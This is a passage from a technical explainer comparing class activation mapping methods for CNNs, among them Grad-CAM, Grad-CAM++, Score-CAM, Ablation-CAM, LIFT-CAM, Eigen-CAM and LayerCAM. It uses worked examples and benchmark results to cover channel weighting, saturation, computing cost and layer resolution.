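A channel can matter under one method but not under another. For example, a 2 × 2 channel might have an activation of 2 at the top left and 0 elsewhere, with a gradient of 3 at the top left and −1 in each of the other cells.

| Method | Calculation | Weight | Heat added at top left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | (3 − 1 − 1 − 1) / 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 3 / (2 + 2 × 3) | 0.375 | 0.75 |
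| XGrad-CAM | (2/2) × 3 | 3 | 6 |

Grad-CAM's weight describes how the class score would change if the channel's pattern became slightly stronger everywhere in the image. The gain at the top left would cancel the losses in the other three cells, so the channel drops out of the map. But the pattern is absent from those three cells, so their gradients only describe what would happen if it appeared there.

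XGrad-CAM's weight measures how the score would change if the channel's existing activation pattern became stronger. Raising the activation of 2 by 1% would raise the score by 0.06. If the network stays linear down to zero, deleting the channel would lower the score by 6, which equals the heat the channel adds to the map. But XGrad-CAM still has only one weight per channel. If the channel had two equally active cells with gradients of 3 and −3, the gradients would cancel and neither cell would appear on the map.

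The value of 0.375 can't be interpreted in the same way. It is positive because Grad-CAM++ ignores the negative gradients, and its size matters only relative to the other channels' weights. The formula can also divide by zero. In the three empty cells, 2 + 2 × (−1) is zero, so α is one divided by zero. Software has to guard against this division, and the ReLU on the gradient then removes those cells.

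### Does Grad-CAM++ differ from a simpler method?

Lerma and Lucas argue that Grad-CAM++ is nearly the same as Grad-CAM with negative gradients set to zero before averaging. Sₖ × gₖ(x) is usually small compared with 2, so α stays close to 1/2 everywhere. A constant α of 1/2 only halves every weight, and rescaling cancels that. For a sample image on VGG-16, most values of α lay between 0.48 and 0.53, and the pattern held across 10,000 photographs.

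Grad-CAM++'s correction for small objects works in the idealized two-boat example, where the gradients are 1, but largely disappears at realistic gradients. With gradients of 0.01, the small boat is 7.7 times fainter than the large one, almost as bad as the factor of eight under Grad-CAM.

Lerma and Lucas also find errors in the derivation. It has only one equation per class for a great many values of α, so there are infinitely many solutions, and it treats α as a constant although it depends on the activations. There is also no reason to choose exp(logit) over, say, exp(2 × logit), which would give different coefficients.

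For an empirical test, they darkened each image wherever its heatmap was low, ran the network again and compared the methods by the resulting probability of the correct class. They used 4,219 photographs that VGG-16 had originally classified correctly with a probability above 50%. The table gives the average ratio of the first-named method's probability to the second's, so a value above 1 favours the first.

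| Comparison | Maps from logits | Maps from probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ against Grad-CAM | 1.24 | 1.27 |
| Positive gradients only against Grad-CAM | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM++ against positive gradients only | 1.06 | 1.01 |

Most of the advantage of Grad-CAM++ therefore comes from discarding negative gradients. "Equivalent" is a fair description for maps from probabilities, but for maps from logits it holds only on average, because the ratio on individual images commonly differed from the average by a factor of up to about 1.5. The test covered only one network.

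The Grad-CAM++ formula is numerically unstable when Sₖ × gₖ(x) is close to −2, where Lerma and Lucas recorded values of α as extreme as −1.4 million. After a ReLU layer, these values don't affect the map. Activations there are never negative, so the product can be negative only where the gradient is negative, and Grad-CAM++ multiplies those cells by zero. In layers whose activations can be negative, the instability can affect the map. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, a theoretical analysis from 2026, also identifies the ratio in Grad-CAM++ as a possible source of abrupt changes in the map when the image or the network changes slightly.

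Grad-CAM++ discards negative gradients, which can make its maps worse at separating classes. When activations are non-negative, no channel can have a negative weight, so nothing cancels the response to a cat's fur in the map for "dog". Fu and colleagues tested this with 100 photographs that each contained objects of exactly two classes. Five people saw a visualization for one class, sharpened with pixel-level gradients, and said which class it highlighted. Answers of "both" or "neither" counted as wrong. The participants were right about 71% of the time with Grad-CAM, 70% with XGrad-CAM and 31% with Grad-CAM++.

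Benchmarks with one object per image cannot detect this failure. When Fu and colleagues masked the hottest regions of ImageNet images, confidence fell most with Grad-CAM++ (0.494), followed by XGrad-CAM (0.491) and Grad-CAM (0.469). Selvaraju and colleagues had earlier found that taking the absolute value of every gradient reduced localization error on ImageNet by 1.5 points, but they kept the signs, partly because the benchmark hardly tests whether a map can separate classes.

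Grad-CAM++ does not always outperform Grad-CAM, even on single-object images. *AgroVisNet* (2026), which presents a small network for recognising crop diseases, compared the two methods on 200 leaf images. Keeping only the regions the map highlighted lowered the network's confidence by an average of 41.5% with Grad-CAM and 61.6% with Grad-CAM++. Lerma and Lucas found the opposite order with a similar test, so the choice between the methods depends on the network and the images. The case for keeping negative gradients is much stronger for images with several classes.

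### Saturated gradients and averaging along a path

All three methods use the gradient at one point, which can mislead when the score has levelled off, a problem called saturation. Suppose a score rises by 1 as an activation goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an activation of 2 the gradient is zero, so the channel gets no weight, although deleting the activation would lower the score by 1. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) treats saturation as a basic defect of plain gradients and proposes integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the input. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the activation of 2 gives the correct change of 1.

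Saturation can affect a map when nonlinear layers follow the target layer. If only global average pooling and a single linear layer follow the last feature maps, the gradient of a logit with respect to those maps is the same for every image, so it cannot saturate.

In digital pathology, networks often divide a large microscope image into patches and pool the patches into one prediction. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review, warns that this pooling can weaken or distort Grad-CAM's gradients and so produce misleading maps. With max pooling, for example, only the highest-scoring patch receives any gradient. The review nevertheless describes Grad-CAM as common in pathology research.

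Several CAM methods use path averaging. *Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) scales the image up from a baseline in steps and averages the resulting maps, which takes a forward and backward pass for every step. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) scales the deep feature maps instead, so the path runs only through the layers after them.

Averaging gradients along a path has its own problems. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, found that the flat parts of the path, where the output barely changes, contribute disproportionately to the result. The result also depends on the baseline. With a black baseline, a black dog's pixels hardly change along the path, so they receive little credit.

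*Expected Grad-CAM* (Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed image with reference images from a dataset to address the baseline problem. The method samples random points on the paths from these references to the input, smooths the result with added noise, and uses it to compute the channel weights. The paper compares ten methods on ImageNet with VGG-16. Its measures include infidelity, which is high when a map poorly predicts how the score responds to changes in the image.

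| Method | Infidelity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Integrated Grad-CAM | 8.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 8.12 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 7.98 |
| XGrad-CAM | 7.88 |
| HiResCAM | 5.73 |
| Expected Grad-CAM | 4.99 |

Expected Grad-CAM had the best score, but its developers explicitly designed it to minimize infidelity and ran the comparison themselves. Their results table also marks lower values as better on a pixel-flipping test and gives Expected Grad-CAM the highest value of all ten methods, but the text counts that test in its favour.

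The other rows provide little evidence that saturation is Grad-CAM's main weakness. Integrated Grad-CAM, which averages along a path from a fixed baseline, did worse than plain Grad-CAM. HiResCAM, which uses ordinary gradients without averaging them, achieved about three quarters of Expected Grad-CAM's improvement with a single backward pass.

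## Weighting channels without gradients: Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM and Eigen-CAM

Gradients measure local sensitivity, which, as Eshghi and colleagues point out, is not necessarily a channel's contribution to the score. The two differ under saturation, for example. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM therefore make a large change and record the new score. Eigen-CAM doesn't use the score.

*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) also objects that gradients are noisy and that Grad-CAM can rank channels wrongly. Wang and colleagues took three channels with Grad-CAM weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021, and showed the network only the part of the image that each channel highlighted. The channel with the highest weight, which marked the animal's head, raised the target score the least. They call this "false confidence". But the mismatch is not always an error, because a Grad-CAM weight applies to each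 unit of activation, so a faint channel can have a high weight and still contribute little. For example, a weight of 2 with a mean activation of 0.1 adds 0.2 to the score, while a weight of 1 with a mean activation of 1 adds 1.

### Score-CAM: showing the network one region at a time

1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps of the target layer.
2. Upsample each feature map to the size of the image and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. This gives one mask per channel.
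3. Multiply the image by each mask, so that only the region where the channel is active stays visible.
4. Run the network on each masked image and record the logit of the target class, minus the logit for a baseline such as a black image. Call the result sₖ.
5. Convert these values into channel weights with a softmax over the channels.
6. Combine the feature maps as in Grad-CAM.

Score-CAM weight of channel k = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

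If three masked images have values of 6, 5 and 2, the weights are 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. The softmax gives most of the weight to the channels with the highest values, which helps to separate classes. In Wang and colleagues' picture of a dog and a cat, the "cat" map covered both animals with raw logits as weights, but only the cat after the softmax. The baseline has no effect in this version, because subtracting the same number from every logit leaves a softmax unchanged.

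Score-CAM's softmax never produces a negative weight, so no channel can count against a class. The method also measures how a region affects the class score, which can differ from the effect of the channel that marked it. Two channels with the same activation pattern produce identical masks, so they get the same weight even if one raises the "cat" logit and the other lowers it.

The result also depends on how the mask hides the rest of the image, because a mostly black picture is unlike the photographs the network trained on. *Poly-CAM* (2022) considers two alternatives. One hides the channel's region and measures how much the class probability falls. The other combines that fall with the rise from showing only the region.

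### Ablation-CAM: deleting one channel at a time

Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, leave the image alone and change the network's internal values:

1. Record the target score y for the unaltered image.
2. Set one feature map to zero, run the later layers and record the new score yₖ.
3. Use the relative drop as the channel's weight, and repeat for every channel.
4. Combine the original feature maps as in Grad-CAM.

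Ablation-CAM weight of channel k = (y − yₖ) / y

In the earlier two-channel network, the cat score is 2.5. Deleting channel 1 lowers it by 2 and deleting channel 2 lowers it by 0.5. Dividing these drops by the original score gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Unlike Score-CAM weights, these can be negative. For "dog", deleting channel 1 raises the score from 0.5 to 1.5, which gives that channel a weight of −2. If the target logit is negative, dividing by it reverses the sign of every weight.

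Ablation-CAM does not reduce to CAM, even on this simple network. Its cat map has values of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 at the top left and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 at the bottom right, a ratio of 8 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 in CAM's map. The drop in score already reflects how active a channel is, so multiplying it by the feature map counts the activation twice and increases the influence of strong channels relative to weak ones. Dividing each drop by the channel's total activation, as XGrad-CAM does with its estimate of the drop, would restore CAM's map.

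Desai and Ramaswamy found that Ablation-CAM differed little from Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, which ends in global average pooling and one linear layer. Keeping only the hottest 20% of pixels lowered confidence by 31.0% with Ablation-CAM and 31.7% with Grad-CAM. On VGG-16, which has extra layers at the end, keeping the hottest 30% lowered confidence by 38.9% with Ablation-CAM and 43.4% with Grad-CAM.

Deleting one channel at a time fails when channels are redundant. Suppose a score equals the total activation of two channels but cannot exceed 1, and each channel has an activation of 1. Deleting either one leaves the score at 1, so both get a weight of zero, even though deleting both would lower the score to 0. The gradients of the score with respect to both channels are also zero.

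### LIFT-CAM and the Shapley view

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, solves this problem by averaging each player's contribution over every order in which the players could join. In the example, the channel that joins first raises the score from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Each channel comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5.

Jung and Oh (2021), in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, argue that this average is the right channel weight:

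Shapley weight of channel k = average over all orders of (score with k and the channels before it − score with only the channels before it)

These weights add up to the difference between the actual score and the score with every channel set to zero. Computing them exactly is impractical because the 512 channels in VGG-16's last layer have too many possible orders to evaluate. As a reference, Jung and Oh used 10,000 random orders, which requires about five million runs of the later layers per image.

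LIFT-CAM, a practical method, needs a single backward pass. It uses DeepLIFT, which replaces each local gradient with the average slope between a reference value and the actual value. In the two-channel example, the total activation rises from 0 to 2 and the score from 0 to 1, so the slope is 0.5 and each channel gets 0.5. A channel's weight is the sum of its cells' contributions.

Jung and Oh used cosine similarity to compare each method's weights with the reference on 500 ImageNet images. Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of weights are in the same proportions.

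| Method | Similarity to Shapley weights |
|---|---|
| LIFT-CAM | 0.980 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.972 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.489 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.406 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.385 |
| Score-CAM | 0.195 |

Score-CAM ranks last, so avoiding gradients does not alone bring the weights closer to each channel's contribution. Grad-CAM's low figure is harder to interpret because its weights measure a channel's effect per unit of activation, while the Shapley weights measure its total effect.

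LIFT-CAM also did better than Grad-CAM when Jung and Oh kept only the highlighted regions. Across ten samples of 1,000 images, VGG-16's confidence fell by an average of 27.9% with LIFT-CAM, 28.2% with Ablation-CAM and 32.1% with Grad-CAM.

On ResNet-50, LIFT-CAM and Ablation-CAM both match the Shapley weights exactly, up to a constant. Confidence fell by 13.2% with their maps, compared with 15.8% with Grad-CAM's. Yet Grad-CAM's map on that network, like CAM's, divides the class score among the cells, while LIFT-CAM's does not because it counts activation twice. A map can therefore do better on this kind of test without accounting for the score more accurately.

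The Shapley results also depend on what counts as a player. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, treats the grid cells, rather than the channels, as players. If the score changes in proportion to the activations, a cell's Shapley value is its activation times its gradient, summed over the channels, which is the HiResCAM map before its ReLU. On a network like ResNet-50, this is also the CAM map. Cells seem the more natural choice because a heatmap is meant to show which places matter.

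Cai's own method, ShapleyCAM, adds a correction for the curvature of the score, which requires one more backward pass. On ResNet-50, it practically tied with Grad-CAM, with average confidence drops of 13.85% and 13.84%.

### Eigen-CAM: the dominant pattern, whatever the class

Muhammad and Yeasin (2020), in *Eigen-CAM*, remove the class score from the calculation:

1. Arrange the target layer's activations in a matrix O, with one row per cell and one column per channel.
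2. Factorize it by singular value decomposition, O = UΣVᵀ.
3. Multiply O by v₁, the first column of V.

Eigen-CAM map = O v₁

The vector v₁ contains one weight per channel. It is the combination of channels that captures the largest share of the activations, known as the first principal component. (Standard principal component analysis first subtracts each channel's mean, but Muhammad and Yeasin's formula does not.)

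In the two-channel network, channel 1 has a single activation of 4 and channel 2 a single activation of 2. The first component is channel 1 alone, so the map is 4 at the top left and 0 elsewhere. Eigen-CAM gives this same map for "cat" and "dog", although the top left counts against "dog". As *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) notes, Eigen-CAM does not reflect the contribution to the class prediction.

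Muhammad and Yeasin count this independence as a strength. In one of their examples, VGG-16 gave "dogsled" a probability of 54% and "collie" 13%, and the Eigen-CAM map marked the collie. The map also barely changed when they added noise that fooled the classifier. Both results are useful for finding objects, but a map that stays the same when the prediction changes cannot show why the prediction changed.

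Even Eigen-CAM's localization results are less favourable than they look. Muhammad and Yeasin report an error of 47.7% for Eigen-CAM on ImageNet with VGG-16, against 56.5% for Grad-CAM. They scored Eigen-CAM's boxes on all images, but Grad-CAM's figure counts every misclassified image as an error. VGG-16 classifies about 72% of these images correctly, so Grad-CAM's boxes were right on roughly 61% of the correctly classified images, compared with 52.3% of all images for Eigen-CAM. Correctly classified images may be easier to localize, so these figures do not show which method draws better boxes.

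### Computing cost

The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels, so Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM each need about 2,048 extra forward passes for one map, while Grad-CAM needs one backward pass. Score-CAM has to run the whole network each time because it changes the input image. Ablation-CAM's passes can take less computation because it changes the target layer, so software can store that layer's activations and run only the layers after it.

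| Method | Extra work for one map with 2,048 channels | Map depends on the class |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 backward pass | Yes |
| LIFT-CAM | 1 modified backward pass | Yes |
| Eigen-CAM | 1 matrix factorization | No |
| Ablation-CAM | 2,048 runs of the later layers | Yes |
| Score-CAM | 2,048 runs of the whole network | Yes |

On ResNet-50, Ablation-CAM doesn't need those runs, because deleting a channel lowers the logit by the channel's mean times its classifier weight.

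Cai reports that processing the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set with ResNet-50 took 30 minutes for Grad-CAM and more than 32 hours for Score-CAM. Score-CAM therefore took at least 64 times as long. This is well below 2,048 times, the number of masked images per input, partly because a graphics processor can handle many masked images at once.

Most attempts to reduce the computation use fewer masks. *Group-CAM* (2021) combines similar feature maps and masks the image once per group, so 2,048 channels sorted into 32 groups would need 32 masked runs. *Decom-CAM* (2023) replaces the channels with a few uncorrelated maps that retain most of their variation. Top-k selection keeps only the k channels that rank highest on a measure that is quick to compute. But if that measure is the gradient, a channel with a saturated gradient may be dropped before masking.

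### Opti-CAM and Fusion-CAM

Instead of scoring the channels separately, Zhang, Torres and colleagues (2023), in *Opti-CAM*, search for the best combination of weights for each image:

1. Combine the feature maps with a starting set of weights.
2. Upsample and rescale the result, and multiply the image by it.
3. Run the network on the masked image and record the target score.
4. Adjust the weights to raise that score, and repeat.

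The number of passes Opti-CAM needs depends on how many times its search adjusts the weights, not on the number of channels. It still needs gradients, but uses them to improve the weights rather than as the weights themselves. The search finds the mask under which the network responds most strongly to the class, which may not be the evidence that produced the original score. Opti-CAM should do well on any test that keeps the highlighted region and measures the score, since it maximizes nearly the same quantity.

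Other methods combine gradient-based and score-based evidence. *FD-CAM* (2022) merges the two kinds of channel weight. Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion-CAM*, merge finished heatmaps, in their main experiments one from Grad-CAM and one from Score-CAM:

1. Set the lowest 10% of pixels in the Grad-CAM map to zero, to remove background noise.
2. Mask the image with each map in turn, and record how far the class score rises above that of a black image.
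3. Add the two maps, weighted by those rises.
4. Weight the combined map and the Score-CAM map in the same way, which gives two values, L₁ and L₂, at each pixel.
5. Merge them according to their similarity, S = 1 − |L₁ − L₂|.

Fusion-CAM value = S × max(L₁, L₂) + (1 − S) × (L₁ + L₂) / 2

Values of 0.8 and 0.6 are similar (S = 0.8) and give 0.78, close to the larger one. Values of 0.9 and 0.1 (S = 0.2) give 0.58. The result is never below the average of the two values, so combining the maps weakens a false hot spot in one of them but does not remove it.

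On ImageNet images, keeping only what the map highlighted lowered confidence by 13.3% with Fusion-CAM, 20.1% with Score-CAM and 26.3% with Grad-CAM. Adding the Grad-CAM and Score-CAM maps together gave a drop of 18.0%. Jung and Oh warn that this kind of test favours maps with high values overall, so part of Fusion-CAM's gain may come from brighter maps. On a combined score from deleting and inserting pixels in order of importance, Fusion-CAM only narrowly beat Group-CAM, by 47.9 to 47.6. Dekdegue and colleagues reported average times per map of 0.02 seconds for Grad-CAM, 0.48 for Group-CAM, 3.38 for Score-CAM and 3.48 for Fusion-CAM.

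### When the extra computation is worthwhile

Grad-CAM already matches CAM at the last convolutional layer of a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, so there is little reason to use a gradient-free method there.

The case for alternatives is stronger for networks like VGG-16, which have nonlinear layers after the target layer. LIFT-CAM is the natural first choice, since it comes closest to the Shapley weights and needs only about as much compute as Grad-CAM. Ablation-CAM comes almost as close and is useful where the software can edit activations but not run a backward pass. However, *DecomCAM* (2024) reports poor results for Ablation-CAM on a version of CLIP and suggests that setting whole channels to zero may not suit large pretrained models.

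Score-CAM needs only the feature maps and a way to run the network on new images, so it can be used on a deployed model that cannot be edited and gives no access to gradients. It takes a few seconds, which is acceptable for a single image. For a large collection, Group-CAM is a substitute that needs less computation. Eigen-CAM is useful for quickly seeing what dominates a layer, but not for answering questions about a particular class.

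These methods all still have the problem of using one weight for a whole feature map. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) points out that Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM share this problem with Grad-CAM, and that it can put heat on parts of an image that the network cannot use. If this is the main concern, HiResCAM addresses it more directly, with a single backward pass.

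## Choosing the layer and the resolution

Every method described so far needs a target layer. Late layers respond to patterns that distinguish classes, such as a dog's face, but their grid is coarse. Early layers have a finer grid, but their channels respond to edges and textures that occur all over an image. The last convolutional layer is the usual choice, and Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps got progressively worse at earlier layers.

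*Bagging Regional Classification Activation Maps for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2022) measured this loss on a ResNet with a 56 × 56 grid in its first stage and a 28 × 28 grid in its last. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ maps from the first two stages were noisier. Even a method designed for intermediate layers scored 30.97% lower on pixel-level localization at the first stage than at the last.

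### What a coarse grid can show

A standard ResNet reduces an image 224 pixels wide to a final grid of 7 × 7 cells. Each cell is 224/7 = 32 pixels wide, so a lung nodule 10 pixels wide fills about a tenth of one cell's area. The map can show roughly where the nodule is, but not its outline.

| Grid | Cell width (pixels) | Width of a 10-pixel nodule (cells) | Share of the final map's values that interpolation supplies |
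|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 32 | 0.3 | 99.9% |
| 14 × 14 | 16 | 0.6 | 99.6% |
| 28 × 28 | 8 | 1.3 | 98.4% |
| 56 × 56 | 4 | 2.5 | 93.8% |

These widths refer to the image that enters the network. If software first shrinks a radiograph from 2,240 pixels wide to 224, each cell of a 7 × 7 map is 320 pixels wide on the original.

*CAMERAS* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2021) points out the 99.9% figure for ResNet. Most software uses bilinear interpolation, which blends the values of neighbouring cells. Between a cell of value 1 and a neighbour of value 0, the heat fades evenly over 32 pixels. This fade looks like detail but reflects nothing in the image.

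Suppose the nodule produces a nonzero value in only one cell of the heatmap. After bilinear interpolation, the region above 20% of the maximum is 51 pixels wide, and a box around it has 26 times the area of a box around the nodule. Displaying the cells as plain squares looks cruder but shows the actual resolution.

The square can also be much smaller than the area that influenced the cell, called its receptive field. In VGG-16, each 3 × 3 convolution widens the receptive field by twice the spacing between cells, and each pooling layer doubles that spacing. A cell in the last convolutional layer therefore has a receptive field 196 pixels wide, but the heatmap shows it as a square 16 pixels wide, with 1/150 of the area. A hot square on a boat could be a response to water 80 pixels away.

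*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, says that reading a cell as the pixels beneath it is "a huge leap of trust", but that CNNs preserve enough location information for the two to correspond roughly. Pixels near the centre of a cell's receptive field usually influence it more than those at the edge, but the heatmap does not show how far that influence extends.

### A finer final grid

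One way to get a finer map is to change the network so that its last layer has more cells. Zhou and colleagues compared the original GoogLeNet, which has a 7 × 7 final grid, with their 14 × 14 version. Top-5 localization error on the ImageNet validation set was 49.34% for the original and 43.00% for the finer version, even though the finer version misclassified more images (13.2% against 11.3%), which raises localization error.

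Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to resolution, but the networks also differed in other ways. To get the finer grid, they removed the last layers of GoogLeNet, added a convolutional layer with 1,024 channels, and fine-tuned the result. Such changes can affect localization on their own. When they added two convolutional layers to their version of AlexNet, localization error fell from 52.16% to 49.53%, and classification also improved. The GoogLeNet result therefore supports using a finer grid but doesn't isolate its effect. The finer map also explains the rebuilt network rather than the original.

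### Comparing methods at the same layer

Researchers often report that Grad-CAM localizes objects better than methods that assign importance to individual pixels. But they usually apply Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer and the pixel-level methods at the input, so they are using Grad-CAM to explain only the last few layers and the other methods to explain the whole network.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, separated the effect of the method from that of the layer by running every method at the input, a middle layer and the final convolutional layer of VGG11 and ResNet18. To use a pixel-level method at a later layer, they treated that layer's feature maps as if they were the input image.

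One test used a 2 × 2 grid of four ImageNet photographs, each from a different class. The network had classified each photograph with at least 99% confidence. A heatmap's score was the share of its positive heat that fell in the quarter containing the class being explained, so a uniform map would score 25%.

Integrated gradients and Input×Gradient (which multiplies each input value by its gradient) placed heat outside the correct quarter almost as often as inside it when applied at the input. Both localized about as well as Grad-CAM when applied at the final layer. This is expected for ResNet18, because activation times gradient at that layer gives the CAM map. VGG11 has more layers at the end, so the agreement there is stronger evidence that the choice of layer caused much of the apparent difference between the methods.

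Grad-CAM did poorly at the input and the middle layer. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) extended the comparison to seven CNNs and all depths. Integrated gradients and Input×Gradient improved steadily towards the final layer, while Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM did poorly except near it. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backwards through the network using special rules, scored well at every depth, but only with suitable settings.

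Blurring also narrowed the gap. On VGG11, integrated gradients at the input outperformed Grad-CAM at the final layer after smoothing with a filter 257 pixels wide. That filter was wider than one of the four photographs, which measured 224 pixels, so the smoothing removed the fine detail that is the main reason to use a pixel-level method. Blurring also helped Input×Gradient on VGG11, but not on a version of the network with batch normalization, which rescales activations between layers.

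A claim that Grad-CAM beats a pixel-level method therefore needs to specify the layer used for each. The usual comparison shows that a coarse map from a late layer localizes better than an unsmoothed map at the input. It doesn't show that averaging gradients within channels is a better way to assign importance. A high score in this test also doesn't establish faithfulness, because a network can use evidence from a neighbouring photograph, for example when two of the four show similar dogs.

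### Enlarged and shifted copies

Enlarging the input image produces a finer final grid without retraining the network. If a ResNet accepts images of different sizes, enlarging a 224-pixel image to 896 pixels produces a 28 × 28 grid. Each cell then covers 8 pixels of the original instead of 32, and its receptive field covers a smaller part of the scene.

CAMERAS, the method that Jalwana and colleagues propose, combines several enlarged copies:

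1. Enlarge the image in seven steps, up to about 1,000 pixels.
2. Keep the last layer's activations and gradients for each copy that the network still assigns to the same class.
3. Resize both to the original image size and average them over the copies.
4. Multiply the averaged activations and gradients at each pixel, add up the channels and apply a ReLU.

Jalwana and colleagues measured how often the map's highest point fell inside the right object. On COCO, a set of everyday photographs, CAMERAS scored 69.9% against Grad-CAM's 57.3% with ResNet-50, but the gain was much smaller with VGG-16, at 55.4% against 54.2%. On PASCAL VOC with VGG-16, CAMERAS scored slightly lower than Grad-CAM, at 86.2% against 86.6%. The test uses only the highest point, so it does not measure whether the map's outlines are accurate. CAMERAS also replaces Grad-CAM's channel averages with separate gradients for each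 location, so some of the gain may come from that change.

The enlarged copies need much more computation, since a 1,000 × 1,000 image has about 20 times as many pixels as a 224 × 224 one. They also change what the map explains, because the averaged map describes the network's responses to all the copies, not just to the original image. A network trained on small images may respond differently when a nodule appears four times as large, even if the predicted class stays the same.

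Shifted copies of an image can add detail to its heatmap at the original image size. Suppose a feature produces a high value in the heatmap cell covering pixels 0 to 31. After a 16-pixel shift, it produces a high value in a cell that corresponds to pixels 16 to 47 of the original. If both responses come from the same small feature, it probably lies where the cells overlap, between pixels 16 and 31. Augmented Grad-CAM, which Eshghi and colleagues describe in their review, uses this kind of information from transformed copies to build a finer map. The calculation assumes that the network's response moves with the image, and each copy needs its own forward and backward pass.

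### Guided Grad-CAM and LayerCAM

Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying an upsampled Grad-CAM map by a pixel-level map from guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation carries gradients back to the image but sets negative ones to zero at every ReLU. In Selvaraju and colleagues' example image of a cat and a dog, the combined map for "tiger cat" shows the cat's stripes and pointed ears but not the dog.

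Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 online workers visualizations of images that contained two kinds of object, and asked which object each visualization depicted. The workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone, so adding Grad-CAM made the visualizations more class-discriminative.

The fine detail in Guided Grad-CAM still comes from guided backpropagation, which gives nearly the same map for every class. If two neighbouring pixels both have a Grad-CAM value of 0.8, and guided backpropagation gives them 0.1 and 0.9, multiplying the maps gives 0.08 and 0.72. This difference is not evidence that the second pixel matters more to "tiger cat" than to another class. Guided Grad-CAM shows pixel-level detail, but it is class-specific only at the resolution of the Grad-CAM grid.

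Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, instead make earlier layers usable by weighting each cell separately:

LayerCAM value at cell x = ReLU( Σₖ ReLU(gₖ(x)) × Aₖ(x) )

Here gₖ(x) is the gradient and Aₖ(x) is the activation. Suppose an edge channel on a 2 × 2 grid has an activation of 1 on a boat's hull and 1 on a pier, with gradients of 0.4 and −0.2. Activations and gradients are zero in the other two cells. Grad-CAM averages the four gradients to 0.05, so it gives both the hull and the pier 0.05. LayerCAM gives the hull 0.4 and the pier 0.

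LayerCAM can produce maps at several depths. Jiang and colleagues combine these maps, taking coarse location from late layers and fine detail from early ones. LayerCAM is more exposed to noisy gradients because it does not average them. Like Grad-CAM++, it also discards negative gradients. HiResCAM keeps them, so it is a better choice for explaining a class score.

### Combining layers

*Poly-CAM* uses earlier layers only to redistribute heat within the regions that later layers have already marked. It starts with a map from the last layer, upsamples it, and multiplies it by a finer map from an earlier layer. Before multiplying, it divides each block of the finer map by the block's mean. For example, if a coarse cell has a value of 0.8 and the four finer cells inside it have values of 4, 0, 0 and 0, their mean is 1. The result is 3.2, 0, 0 and 0, which still averages 0.8. (This leaves out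 the small effect of interpolation.)

The Poly-CAM paper compares the methods by adding pixels to a blurred image in order of importance, removing them in the same order, and recording the class probability. A higher combined score is better.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| LayerCAM | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Zoom-CAM, which also combines gradients from several layers | 0.46 | 0.37 |
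| Poly-CAM, best variant | 0.46 | 0.39 |

The developers also found LayerCAM and Zoom-CAM maps noisier than Poly-CAM's. When they used an early layer alone, with the same channel weights as Poly-CAM, the maps lost most of their class-specificity and highlighted elements all over the image. The best variant of Poly-CAM avoids gradients but runs the network on two masked images for every channel, or 2,944 runs for the five layers used in VGG-16.

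*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simpler method, RefineCAM. It upsamples the maps from an early layer and the chosen deeper layers to the image size and multiplies them, so a pixel stays hot only if it is fairly hot in all of them. *Shallow Feature Matters for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) had also multiplied shallow and deep feature maps, on the grounds that ordinary fusion buries shallow features in background noise.

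Domeniconi and colleagues tested five CAM methods on four networks and found that RefineCAM raised their quality score in 13 of the 20 combinations. With Grad-CAM++, the score rose from 0.37 to 0.51 on ResNet18 but fell from 0.15 to 0.07 on Swin-Tiny, a transformer. Guided Grad-CAM got worse on all four networks.

This test compared RefineCAM with each method's map from the shallowest layer, which is usually poor, so the results do not show that RefineCAM beats an ordinary last-layer map. Compact maps also score higher, and multiplying several maps tends to make the result more compact. RefineCAM cannot recover anything that a deeper map leaves out. If the 7 × 7 map is zero around a nodule, the product is zero there too.

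Another option is to train an extra component to produce the detail. F-CAM, for example, attaches a trainable decoder to the classifier and uses assumptions about images to improve boundaries. Eshghi and colleagues note that F-CAM is therefore less purely an explanation of an existing model. They also warn that high-resolution methods can amplify noise when they identify the class evidence poorly.

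### Choosing and reporting the layer

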